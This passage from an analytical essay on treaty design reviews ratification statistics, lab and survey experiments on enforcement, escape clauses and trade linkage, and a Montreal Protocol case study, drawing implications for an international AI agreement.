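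A better test is to enter each feature separately in the same kind of year-by-year data. *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, 2021) does this for 178 treaties and 154 countries, although it mainly examines whether treaties attract more members if they let non-governmental organisations attend meetings. The table converts some of the estimates in its appendix into percentage changes in the odds of ratification. The first row repeats the earlier study's figures, which are changes in the number of ratifications.

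| Data | Targets | Monitoring and enforcement | Dispute settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bernauer and colleagues, 211 treaties to 2006 | −30% | +6% each (not significant) | +29% |
| Koubi and colleagues, 178 treaties to 2000 | −16% | −9% (not significant) | +28% |
| Koubi and colleagues, 53 treaties that any country can join | −27% | +95% | +1% (not significant) |
| Koubi and colleagues, 22 well-known treaties | +77% | −74% | −54% |

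The second row covers the same years and uses the same unit of analysis as Spilker and Koubi's study, yet it closely matches the first row, so switching from treaty totals to yearly decisions does not explain the disagreement. The disagreement arises, at least in large part, from grouping the three features together.

In the last two rows, enforcement terms nearly double the odds of ratification in one group of treaties and cut them by three quarters in another, which is a reason not to read much into any of these numbers. The estimates for the group of 22 deserve the least weight because the group is small for a model with so many variables, but even among the larger groups the effect is positive in some and negative in others. In their full data, which run to 2011, Koubi and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that countries were somewhat more likely to ratify treaties with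 monitoring and enforcement.

The year-by-year format also makes the results look more certain than they are. Spilker and Koubi have 538,036 observations but only 220 treaties, and a treaty's text is the same in every observation of it. When Koubi and colleagues grouped their observations by treaty to allow for this, the margin of error on targets grew about fourfold, and none of the three features had a significant effect. Aid to developing countries still roughly tripled the odds of joining. Spilker and Koubi report that their result holds after the same adjustment, so the evidence that hard treaties deter countries from joining is not just an artefact of the sample size, though it is still weak evidence about penalties.

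Domestic approval rules explain little of the disagreement. Spilker and Koubi included them and the earlier study did not, but the same countries, with the same constitutions, could join every treaty in the data, so the rules cannot make one treaty more popular than another. They do affect whether a particular country ratifies. The odds of ratification were about a third lower where the constitution requires a legislative supermajority, as it does for treaties in the United States, while a simple-majority requirement had no significant effect. A country with a simple-majority rule was more than twice as likely to ratify a soft treaty as a country with a supermajority rule was to ratify a hard one.

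These studies suggest that precise targets discourage some countries from joining and that the enforcement terms in environmental treaties have no consistent effect. These findings may not hold for treaties on other subjects. Spilker and Koubi expect written enforcement terms to matter most where members cannot punish a breach by copying it, as with pollution, where retaliating would mean polluting more. States can respond in kind to a breach of an arms treaty, and probably to a breach of a limit on AI development, so they may care less about the penalties written into such treaties.

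### Free riding and following others

In Barrett's basic model, an outsider gains more from staying out as membership grows, because the members then do more. The ratification records support only part of this. In the study of 211 treaties, those on global public goods had 45 percent fewer ratifications, as free-riding theory predicts. But Spilker and Koubi found that countries became more likely to ratify as others did. Going from the lowest number of earlier ratifications to the highest raised a country's yearly chance of ratifying by 10 percentage points, about a hundred times the effect of a hard treaty. Ratifications within the same region had a similarly large effect.

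Later countries probably join partly because a treaty suits them for the same reasons it suited earlier members, and no list of coded features captures all of those reasons. But if imitation explains even a modest part of their joining, negotiators may gain more from signing up a few influential countries early than from softening the text.

Minimum-participation rules may help for a related reason. *The Participation Dilemma*, Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa's survey of research on environmental treaties, describes a 2012 study of 55 agreements by Justin Leinaweaver. Treaties with such rules attracted more ratifications. So did treaties with precise targets, contrary to most of the results above. The survey suggests that both features make the commitment more credible, so a government can expect others to do their share.

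### Does flexibility bring states in?

Far fewer studies have tested whether ways out of a treaty attract members. In a 2008 study, Von Stein examined two climate treaties, the 1992 framework convention and the Kyoto Protocol. According to Bellelli and colleagues, the study found that flexible terms make ratification easier and can offset some of the deterrent effect of tighter obligations.

They add that it is hard to generalise from two treaties. The comparison is also awkward. Kyoto set numerical targets only for the countries listed in an annex, so most of the states that ratified it accepted no target. Its best-known flexible terms let countries trade emission allowances and earn credit for cuts made abroad. These terms make a duty cheaper to meet, but they do not let a government suspend it in a bad year, as an escape clause would.

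Trade offers better evidence, because countries differ in their ability to use the same escape clause. Any WTO member may impose antidumping duties, but only after an investigation under its domestic law, so a country without such a law cannot use this right in practice. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt 2008) compares countries with and without antidumping laws. Those with a law were more willing to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. Beshkar and Bond cite the first two results.

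The influence could run the other way, from joining the WTO to adopting an antidumping law, and Kucik and Reinhardt did find that countries joining the WTO were more likely to adopt one. Their statistical model accounts for this and for the fact that countries choose whether to join, and the three results remained. As in the IMF dispute, such corrections are only as good as the assumptions behind them. They still make this study more convincing than most work on flexibility, which only compares treaties that have escape clauses with treaties that do not.

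The finding on applied tariffs matters because a government can agree to a limit it would never have exceeded anyway, whereas lower tariffs in practice suggest a real concession. But they may overstate the concession, since a country can cut its tariffs and then restore some of the protection by imposing antidumping duties on the imports that hurt its producers most.

This is probably the closest the statistics come to showing a bargain between enforcement and flexibility. The WTO has stronger enforcement than most treaties, and countries that could use its main escape were more willing to join. This does not show that those countries would have refused to join without the escape, or that they objected to the enforcement more than to the tariff cuts.

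### Deeper trade agreements have more ways out

In *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) studied 587 preferential trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. Countries in these agreements give each other better access to their markets than they give to outsiders. The researchers scored each agreement's depth by counting how many of 48 provisions it contained on matters such as services, investment and patents. They measured flexibility first by counting how many of four escape clauses an agreement contained: general safeguards, antidumping duties, duties against subsidised imports, and relief for countries that cannot pay their foreign bills. Their second measure of flexibility was the longest period that a country had to phase out its tariffs, which ran up to 25 years.

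Deeper agreements were more flexible on both measures. The deepest agreement was 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to contain all four escape clauses, and its phase-in was about eight years longer. These estimates control for the members' income, trade, political system and WTO membership.

The pattern was weaker among democracies. Shallow agreements between democracies averaged 2.9 escape clauses, compared with 2.0 where at least one member was not a democracy. Deep agreements averaged about 3.6 in both groups. Baccini and colleagues argue that voters punish politicians for visible tariffs, so democratic governments want less visible forms of protection whether or not an agreement is deep. If they are right, governments would have asked for some escape clauses even without deep commitments to offset.

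Escape clauses also came with restrictions. Some agreements allowed safeguards only while tariffs were being phased out, and others set a minimum margin of dumping before a member could respond. An agreement with all four escape clauses was 83 percentage points more likely to have at least one such restriction than an agreement with none. Part of that gap is automatic, since an agreement with no escape clauses has little to restrict, but the relationship held when Baccini and colleagues left those agreements out. This fits the models in which an escape clause works only if countries must give something up to use it. Exporters benefit from such limits because they lose sales when a foreign government uses an escape clause too freely. During South Korea's trade talks with the United States, for example, Korean carmakers lobbied to make it harder for the Americans to impose antidumping duties.

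The study does not test which of two explanations accounts for the link between depth and flexibility. Governments may promise more because they know they can escape. Or they may settle on a deep agreement first and then face demands for protection from the industries that stand to lose from it. Baccini and colleagues think the second is more common in these negotiations, because governments usually announce how ambitious an agreement will be long before they discuss its escape clauses. In that case, the escape clauses are still a concession, but one made to domestic industries, and it is unclear whether the agreement would have collapsed without them.

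The depth score also has a weakness, because it counts provisions rather than measuring depth in Downs and colleagues' sense. Longer, more detailed agreements tend to contain more provisions of every kind, including escape clauses, so length alone could produce some of the correlation. This objection applies less to phase-in periods, since a longer text does not by itself give countries more years to cut a tariff.

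The measures of depth and flexibility also do not cover what happens to a member that breaks the agreement. The study therefore supports the claim that states want more ways out when they promise more, but it does not test whether they also want more ways out when others can punish them.

### How often states leave

Governments rarely use exit clauses, however highly they value them. Spilker and Koubi note that countries very rarely withdraw from environmental treaties they have ratified. Helfer's count of exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004 averages about 26 a year worldwide, and the treaties that states left lost an average of eight members each.

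States sometimes rejoin treaties they have left. In the appendix to *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Koubi and colleagues excluded five of their 178 treaties as a check because these were recorded as entering into force several times within a short period, for instance because states had withdrawn and then rejoined.

Rare exits fit several different views of what exit clauses do. An exit clause may be worth having as insurance even if a state never uses it. Most treaties may require so little that nobody needs to leave, as Downs and colleagues would expect. The threat of leaving may also win concessions, in which case a count of exits misses the occasions when the clause mattered most. States can also stay in a treaty and quietly ignore it, particularly if nobody punishes them. Automatic penalties would remove that last option, so states might leave a strictly enforced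 AI agreement more often than these figures suggest.

### Missing treaties and unequal states

These studies, like Koremenos's, leave out negotiations that failed. Suppose governments open twenty negotiations, ten over treaties with strong penalties and ten over treaties without. Six of the first ten collapse because of the penalties, while the other four and all ten without penalties succeed. If every completed treaty attracts 100 members, a researcher who compares the two groups will find no difference in membership and will miss the six treaties that the penalties prevented.

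Bernauer and colleagues offer a partial defence. If negotiators agreed only on terms that nearly everyone would accept, treaties should have similar numbers of members, but some have a handful and others more than 150. This shows that negotiators keep some terms that states dislike, though they may well be quicker to drop a penalty than a target. Bernauer and colleagues think they probably underestimate how much targets, and perhaps enforcement, deter countries. They also accept that the dilemma between depth and participation may arise during negotiations, before there is a treaty to ratify.

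The other difficulty is that every country's ratification counts the same. The United States, then the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Kyoto has 109 ratifications in the data on 211 treaties, and the United States would have added only one.

Bernauer and colleagues' main findings held for large and small countries, rich and poor ones, and democracies and autocracies, so there is no sign that enforcement terms deter powerful countries in particular. But even the top tenth of countries by population or income includes well over a dozen, and a model of their average behaviour is weak evidence of what any one of them would do. An AI agreement that 150 states ratified without the United States and China would be among the most widely ratified treaties in these data, but it would not cover most of the world's frontier AI development.

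## Laboratory and survey experiments on joining and enforcement

Experimenters can offer some people an agreement with a penalty and others an agreement without one, then see who joins. This avoids the selection effects in treaty data. But laboratory players are typically students who can win a few euros, and survey respondents judge hypothetical treaties.

### Deposits that cheaters lose

Most of the laboratory games share a basic structure. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a version in which five players each decide whether to contribute to a shared good. A player who holds back keeps 5 tokens, while a player who contributes gives 2 tokens to everyone in the group, including themselves. Each player therefore earns 3 tokens more by holding back, whatever the others do. Yet each gets 10 tokens if all five contribute and 5 if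 nobody does.

*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) added an automatic penalty to a game of this kind. Players who join an agreement pay a deposit. If too few join, they get their deposits back immediately and everyone plays without an agreement. If enough join, members who keep their commitment get their deposits back and those who break it lose theirs. With the payoffs above, any deposit of more than 3 tokens would make cheating unprofitable. The penalty is about as automatic as it can be, because cheaters have already paid it.

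When the agreement needed every player, the group earned nearly as much as it could have under full cooperation, so the automatic penalty did not deter players from joining. The deposit worked far less well, and sometimes disrupted cooperation, when the agreement needed only some of the players.

The five-player payoffs may explain why. If three members are enough, each gets 6 tokens, just 1 more than without an agreement, while the two outsiders get 11 each. Everyone would rather be an outsider, and the deposit doesn't change this because outsiders don't pay one. In Barrett's models, penalties for breach in general have the same limitation.

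The game also exposed its members to less risk than a treaty might. A player who complied always got the deposit back, whereas a government may worry that inspectors will wrongly accuse it or that a crisis will force it to break its promise. People who accept a penalty they can be sure of avoiding might still refuse one they could face despite trying to comply.

McEvoy and colleagues (2008) ran games in which members of an agreement could cheat and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Total contributions fell, partly because many members cheated and partly because an agreement now needed more members to be worth joining. In the five-player example, three members who each pay 1.5 tokens for enforcement get only 4.5 tokens each, less than they would get with no agreement, so they need a fourth. Contributions rose significantly when the experimenters allowed an agreement to form only if everyone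 joined.

### Players who block a profitable agreement

In those games the experimenters decided how many members an agreement needed. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2015), the players voted on the number before deciding whether to join. In theory, players who care only about their own earnings will vote for the number that is best for the group, and an agreement of that size will form.

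This happened when the best agreement included everyone. When the best agreement needed only some of the players, they often deliberately blocked agreements that would have made them better off. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that the players thought it unfair to let others free ride. In the example with three members, a player who refuses to be the third loses 1 token and makes each of the two outsiders lose 6.

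Barrett's and Finus's models leave out this motive because they assume that states join whenever joining benefits them. If governments share it, partial agreements may be even harder to reach than those models imply. The result also fits Leinaweaver's finding that environmental treaties with minimum-participation rules attract more ratifications, though few of those treaties require every state to join.

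Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that groups often came close to the best possible result if every player had to take part in negotiating a lowest common denominator. This supports the case for a modest duty that everyone accepts, but only where nobody can leave the talks, and states can leave.

### Cutting outsiders off from trade

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether non-party measures can solve the free-riding problem. Players could contribute to a shared good, and they also gained from trading with each other. Each trading partner was worth 3 tokens a round in some groups and 1 in others. Players could either keep trade separate from the shared good, so that everyone traded freely, or link the two, so that contributors traded only with contributors and non-contributors only with non-contributors.

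Linking makes holding back less attractive, but only if enough others contribute. When each partner is worth 1 token and four others contribute, a player gets 14 by contributing and 13 by holding back. If only three others contribute, the player gets 11 by contributing and 12 by holding back. When each partner is worth 3 tokens, three other contributors are enough for contributing to earn more than holding back.

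The experiment compared two rules for adopting linkage. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed linkage on the whole group, and nobody had to contribute. Under the multilateral rule, linkage needed three votes out of five, or four when trade was worth less, and everyone who voted for it then had to contribute for five rounds. Each group played five rounds without linkage, then voted four times, with five rounds after each vote. Twenty groups of German students played under each combination of rule and trade value, and each token was worth 4 euro cents.

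The table gives the share of groups that linked and the average contribution rate across all groups, calculated from the study's results.

| Rule and value of each trading partner | Contributions before any vote | Groups linking after first vote | Contributions after first vote | Groups linking after last vote | Contributions after last vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral, 3 tokens | 40% | 80% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
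| Multilateral, 3 tokens | 44% | 50% | 65% | 95% | 96% |
| Unilateral, 1 token | 46% | 100% | 58% | 75% | 59% |
| Multilateral, 1 token | 40% | 40% | 54% | 75% | 81% |

Groups under the unilateral rule were quicker to try linkage, but it often failed, especially when trade was worth little. In 15 of 18 such failures, the group either kept linking without success or gave up. Groups under the multilateral rule started slowly, but once they linked, nearly everyone contributed, including most players who had voted against it and were free not to contribute.

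Averages across all groups are the safer comparison, because the experimenters assigned only the voting rule and the value of trade, while the groups chose whether to link. Groups that linked under the multilateral rule contributed 97 to 100 percent of the time, but more cooperative players may have been more likely to vote for linkage, which would again be a selection effect.

A further treatment that kept the majority vote but dropped the duty to contribute did no better than the unilateral rule. The vote alone was evidently not enough, and players needed to know that the others were bound to contribute.

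### What voters want in a climate agreement

A government that wants to join a treaty may also need its voters to accept the terms. In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, Bechtel and Scheve (2012) surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom and 2,500 in the United States. They published the study in 2013 as *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, but the figures below come from the 2012 version.

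Each respondent saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The researchers drew the terms of every agreement at random, a method called a conjoint experiment, to measure how much each term changed an agreement's chance of being chosen.

| Change in the agreement | Effect on support |
| --- | --- |
| Cost rises from 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP | −10 points |
| Cost rises from 0.5 to 2 percent of GDP | About −25 points |
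| Members rise from 20 to 80 countries | +9 points |
| Members rise from 20 to 160 countries | +15 points |
| Medium sanction instead of none | −2 points |
| High sanction instead of none | −5 points |

A low sanction made an agreement more popular than no sanction, but only in France and Germany. High sanctions reduced support in all four countries. If the effects add up, going from 20 members to 80 would raise support by more than a high sanction would lower it.

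These sanctions were small, however. The survey expressed them as a monthly sum per household, and the high one works out to about $43 for Americans, while the agreement could cost more than $200. Respondents may have treated the sanction as one more expense. The survey also did not vary whether the sanction would be automatic.

Attitudes to sanctions depended on how strongly people supported climate cooperation. Among strong supporters, a low sanction raised support by about 4 points and a medium one did not reduce it. Among the less committed, a medium sanction lowered support by about 7 points. The less committed also disliked monitoring by the United Nations or Greenpeace, perhaps because they expected those bodies to push for deeper cuts. Respondents in general preferred monitoring by an independent commission to monitoring by national governments.

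Voters may be warier of outside courts than of outside inspectors. *Treaty Design and Trade Attitudes* (2016) reports a conjoint experiment on a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. Germans favoured an agreement that left disputes to domestic courts and opposed one with international arbitration. Yet environmental treaties that send disputes to an outside body tend to have more ratifications. This may be because arbitration was prominent and controversial in the trade debate, while few voters have heard of the dispute clause in an environmental treaty.

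### Public support for AI agreements

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied enforcement, inspection or exit terms in an international AI agreement. An earlier experiment, reported in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, did vary enforcement. It surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and India between June and August 2024. The hypothetical agreements had 40, 80, 120 or 160 members and left enforcement to a global system, a group of countries, each country itself or nobody. Respondents cared most about wide participation, and they strongly supported some of the enforcement options. The options specified who would enforce the agreement but not what would happen to a country that broke it.

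In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Proposals that put safety ahead of innovation had a 12-point advantage. International rules had an advantage of only about 3 points over national ones. In the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

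Other surveys give a more favourable picture of American opinion. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans preferred to have multinational bodies and public-private partnerships oversee AI, even though they rated American dominance in AI as very important. In a University of Maryland poll from the summer of 2025, 74 percent of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. But the poll asked about the ban and the agency together, so it can't show whether including the agency raised or lowered support for the treaty.

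American support for restraint seems to depend on what rivals do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled weapons, rising to 53 percent if another country was developing them. Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (2026) found that Americans and Chinese each trust their own government most on AI governance and the rival government least. Inspectors from a neutral body might therefore be easier to defend at home than inspectors sent by the other side.

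### From students and voters to governments

Laboratory experiments most consistently find that requiring everyone to join helps, but this result depends on a threat that the experimenters enforced. If one player refused, the agreement did not form, and the others could not then decide to proceed without that player. As Barrett objected, states can drop such a rule and do so. The result is more likely to hold for an AI agreement between two or three leading powers, because none would want to limit itself while its main rival carried on. Each could therefore believe that its own refusal would end the deal.

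Students who voted for linkage could not cheat during the next five rounds. Ratification gives governments a similar but weaker assurance, so the need for binding commitments plausibly applies to governments too.

Trade penalties are harder to transfer from the laboratory to real treaties. Barrett and Dannenberg gave all five players equal weight, so four could isolate the fifth while losing little themselves. Countries that isolated the United States or China would lose far more. Deposits raise a similar problem, because a great power would have to deposit something worth more than it could gain by cheating, with a holder it could not pressure into returning it.

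The surveys are informative about democracies, where voters can punish a government for joining or staying out. Together with the ratification data, in which enforcement terms have no consistent effect, they suggest that voters' dislike of penalties is not the main obstacle to strong enforcement. Leaders may object for reasons that voters rarely consider, such as wanting to remain free to act in a crisis.

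None of these experiments tested whether an escape clause brings in reluctant members. Barrett and Dannenberg did let players bound by the multilateral rule withdraw by voting against linkage after five rounds. Participation still grew, from 50 to 95 percent of groups when trade was valuable and from 40 to 75 percent when it was not. But every group under that rule had the same exit, so the experiment cannot show how many players would have joined without it.

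## The Montreal Protocol: grace periods, adjustments and trade bans on outsiders

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players contributed more to a shared good when contributors refused to trade with non-contributors. The Montreal Protocol put the same kind of pressure on governments, and combined it with binding cuts, delays, exemptions and, from 1990, funding. The treaty protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 the main threats to it were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and a related group of chemicals called halons. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams and as solvents, and halons were used in fire extinguishers.

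### The first cuts and the special terms

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reprints the original text, which froze each party's CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989. The limit was to fall to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998, with similar limits on production. For halons, the text required only a freeze. A two-thirds majority of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, could cancel the 50 percent step.

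The treaty bans reservations, so a state that wanted special treatment had to negotiate it into the text. One clause let a party add the output of factories already under construction or contract in September 1987, if its national legislation had provided for them by the start of that year. This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new CFC plants. Another clause let the members of the European Economic Community (EEC) meet their consumption limits jointly, so one could use more if another used less.

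Developing countries got the largest concession, the ten-year delay in Article 5. During the delay, each country could use up to 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person a year, far more than most of them were using. The combined allowance for China and India was more than 500,000 tonnes a year, about half of world use in 1986. If both had used their full allowance, they would have roughly cancelled out a 50 percent cut by everyone else.

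A developing country could withdraw only after it had been subject to the cuts for four years, so it could not use the grace period and then leave just before its obligations began.

### Tightening the limits by vote

Article 2(9) lets the parties tighten an obligation without requiring every government to ratify the change, whereas most flexible terms loosen obligations. The parties used it quickly. The table shows the CFC limits for developed countries, as a share of 1986 consumption, in the original text and in the consolidated *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

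| Year | Original limit | Limit after adjustments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 0, except for essential uses |
| 1999 | 50% | 0, except for essential uses |

Under the 1987 rule, a majority for an adjustment had to include parties responsible for at least half of total consumption, which protected the heaviest users. The later rule requires separate majorities, which lets developing countries as a group block a change. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The voting rule may still matter, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

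Adjustments cover only chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a new one takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

### Exemptions and the case of methyl bromide

After a phase-out date, a party may still produce or import a chemical for uses that the parties together agree are essential. The test is whether a technically and economically feasible alternative exists. Unlike the NPT's withdrawal clause, this exemption does not let a government declare its own emergency. *Economics of 'Essential Use Exemptions' for Metered-dose Inhalers under the Montreal Protocol* (DeCanio and Norman, 2007) examines one candidate for exemption, CFC-powered inhalers for people with asthma.

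Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, was the hardest test of this system. The treaty limited developed countries to 30 percent of their 1991 consumption in 2003 and 2004, then to zero from 2005 except for "critical uses". It exempted quarantine fumigation of traded goods from these limits.

The United States, which had consumed 25,528 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, asked for large exemptions for its growers. For 2005 the parties authorised 9,553 tonnes, more than the general limit had allowed the year before. They capped new production and imports at 30 percent of the 1991 level, so the rest had to come from stockpiles.

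| Year | US critical uses authorised (tonnes) | Share of 1991 consumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 17% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2013 | 562 | 2% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |

By 2016, the last year of exemptions, only strawberry growers and cured pork producers still had them. Over twelve years the clause worked more like a slower phase-out than the loophole it had appeared to be in 2005.

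The arrangement resembles Beshkar and Bond's model, in which a government has to prove its need but does not have to compensate its partners. American officials repeatedly had to justify each use before an expert committee, and this became harder as alternatives improved. If the United States had been allowed to judge its own need, the exemptions might have lasted much longer. Nobody knows whether, without the exemptions, it would have broken the ban or left the treaty.

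### What Article 4 does to outsiders

The original Article 4 set out several restrictions on trade with states outside the treaty:

- Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from outsiders.
- From 1993, developing-country parties could not export the chemicals to outsiders.
- Parties were to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too.
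- They were also to consider banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with CFCs.

The 1987 text still allowed developed countries to export to outsiders, but an accounting rule discouraged it. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to outsiders. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to an outsider was counted as consuming 80 tonnes in 1992 but 100 tonnes in 1993, so the sale used up part of its own limit. The parties later banned such exports. In 1993 they judged the last item in the list unworkable and dropped it.

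Under Article 4(8), a country outside the treaty can avoid the import bans if it meets the treaty's limits, reports its data and persuades a meeting of the parties that it has done so. The bans therefore target free riding rather than refusal to sign. A government that objects to the treaty on principle can keep its trade by cutting controlled substances as much as members do, though it gets no vote on later adjustments.

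Under a further paragraph, a state counts as an outsider for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. So a party that does not accept an amendment can face a ban on trade in the chemicals that amendment covers, while still trading freely in the rest.

### Who joined first and what the others asked for

The treaty could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states or regional organisations that together represented at least two thirds of 1986 consumption. This condition protected the early members from cutting consumption alone while the largest users carried on.

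The table shows when the major powers joined the treaty and its 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers a newer group of chemicals. The Kigali dates come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025).

| Party | Montreal Protocol | Kigali Amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | April 1988 | October 2022 |
| Japan | September 1988 | December 2018 |
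| Soviet Union, later Russia | November 1988 | October 2020 |
| EEC, later European Union | December 1988 | September 2018 |
| China | June 1991 | June 2021 |
| India | June 1992 | September 2021 |

China and India held back from joining because they thought the grace period was not enough. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. China called for an international fund. India also wanted access to the technology for making substitutes, and wanted its duties to depend on receiving both the money and the technology.

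They got much of this in London in 1990, when the parties created the Multilateral Fund. It pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined, in effect an $80 million incentive for them to do so.

The London text also says that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon" the money and technology. A developing country that has done all it can may notify the other parties that it cannot comply because the help was inadequate. The non-compliance procedure then stops for that country until the parties meet and decide what to do. Donors who fail to pay therefore lose some of their right to complain, though the country is not automatically released from its obligations.

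### How the parties handled Russia

Article 8 of the original text left the parties to decide at later meetings how to respond to non-compliance. The procedure they devised had been running for only six years when Victor (1996) assessed it, and Russia was its first serious case. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The Soviet economy had collapsed, and Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund because it was not a developing country under Article 5. Russia and several other eastern European states asked for more time.

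The parties did not change the deadline. They supported international aid for Russia's phase-out, tied it to regular progress reports, and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals to protect other countries' markets. Russia objected to the export restrictions, but the parties adopted them anyway. Foreign donors, including the Global Environment Facility, then helped pay for the phase-out. Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

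Both sides of the argument over compliance can cite this case. Russia lacked the capacity to comply, and it came into compliance mainly through money and negotiation, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. But the aid came with conditions, and the trade restrictions hurt Russia. The parties chose these measures rather than applying them automatically, and they were dealing with a weakened power that needed their money. It is hard to imagine them treating the United States in the same way.

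The parties later added one automatic consequence for noncompliance to the treaty. Under Article 4A, a party that cannot stop producing a chemical for its own use by the deadline must ban exports of used and recycled supplies of it. The ban closes a route by which new CFCs could be sold abroad falsely labelled as recycled. The penalty is modest, and the party in breach has to impose it on itself.

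### Whether the treaty was shallow

Downs and colleagues counted the ozone treaty among the shallow ones, and Barrett's 1994 models gave a theoretical reason to expect its first cuts to be close to what states would have done anyway. The American case supports this view. An official estimate from the 1980s put the benefits to Americans of cutting CFCs alone at more than $1.3 trillion, mostly from fewer skin cancers, against costs of about $21 billion. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, concludes that unilateral action was worthwhile for the United States and some other countries. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, found that economic arguments contributed significantly to Washington's decision to lead the negotiations.

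Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested the idea across countries. If each government provides only as much ozone protection as suits it, given what the others do, cuts should rise almost linearly with national income. They found this pattern in CFC cuts from the late 1980s. In a related working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, they found that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation. On this view, the treaty mainly formalized cuts its members had already chosen to make.

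Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures were estimates by the World Resources Institute rather than government reports, and that the method of estimation seemed to create the link with income. For example, if a statistician knows only that a region cut 100 tonnes, and divides the cut among its countries in proportion to income, a later researcher will find that richer countries cut more, even if they did not. The estimates also overstated the cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the figures that countries had reported to the United Nations, the straight-line pattern disappeared.

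Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments could respond only to the information available at the time, which was the institute's data. That may be a fair point about what each government believed the others were doing, but it does not justify using estimates in place of a government's own actual cuts, which the study set out to explain.

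Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions implied by cooperation with those implied by each country acting in its own interest. They concluded that the Montreal Protocol had a real effect.

Timing complicates all of these studies. Governments negotiated for years before 1987, so some early cuts may have anticipated the treaty, much as IMF members lifted restrictions before accepting Article VIII. Technology also changed the baseline. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them. A complete phase-out therefore required less of governments in 1996 than it would have in 1987, but firms had invested in substitutes partly because they expected regulation.

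The first cuts were probably shallow for the United States, but the cross-country evidence that they were shallow for everyone is weak. The later cuts look deeper. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs before it joined, so even a delayed phase-out was a large change. Whether the 1987 cuts were shallow may matter less than the order of events. Governments joined when the treaty required little, and its members could then tighten the requirements.

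### Trade bans, money or cheap substitutes

Barrett has long argued that the trade measures made the difference. *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* summarizes Barrett (2009) as crediting the treaty's success to credible sanctions, well-designed enforcement and a clear goal. The dates support a narrower claim, because the United States, Japan and the EEC ratified before any trade ban took effect and before the fund existed. Neither the bans nor the fund convincingly explains why the largest users joined, particularly since the bans got most of their force from those users' own markets.

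The import ban began in 1990 and the parties agreed on the fund that June, so states that joined later faced both at almost the same time. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* attributes India's decision to join in 1992 to both, since its potential export market was shrinking and members had promised to help pay for the phase-out. India had also asked for money in the negotiations and joined after getting it. That is better evidence that the fund influenced ratification than the general correlation between aid and ratification, but it does not show that the fund would have been enough by itself.

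Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, tested whether governments' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected free riding as a motive. This result is consistent with the trade bans having removed the gains from free riding, but also with joining having cost so little that nobody had much to gain by staying out.

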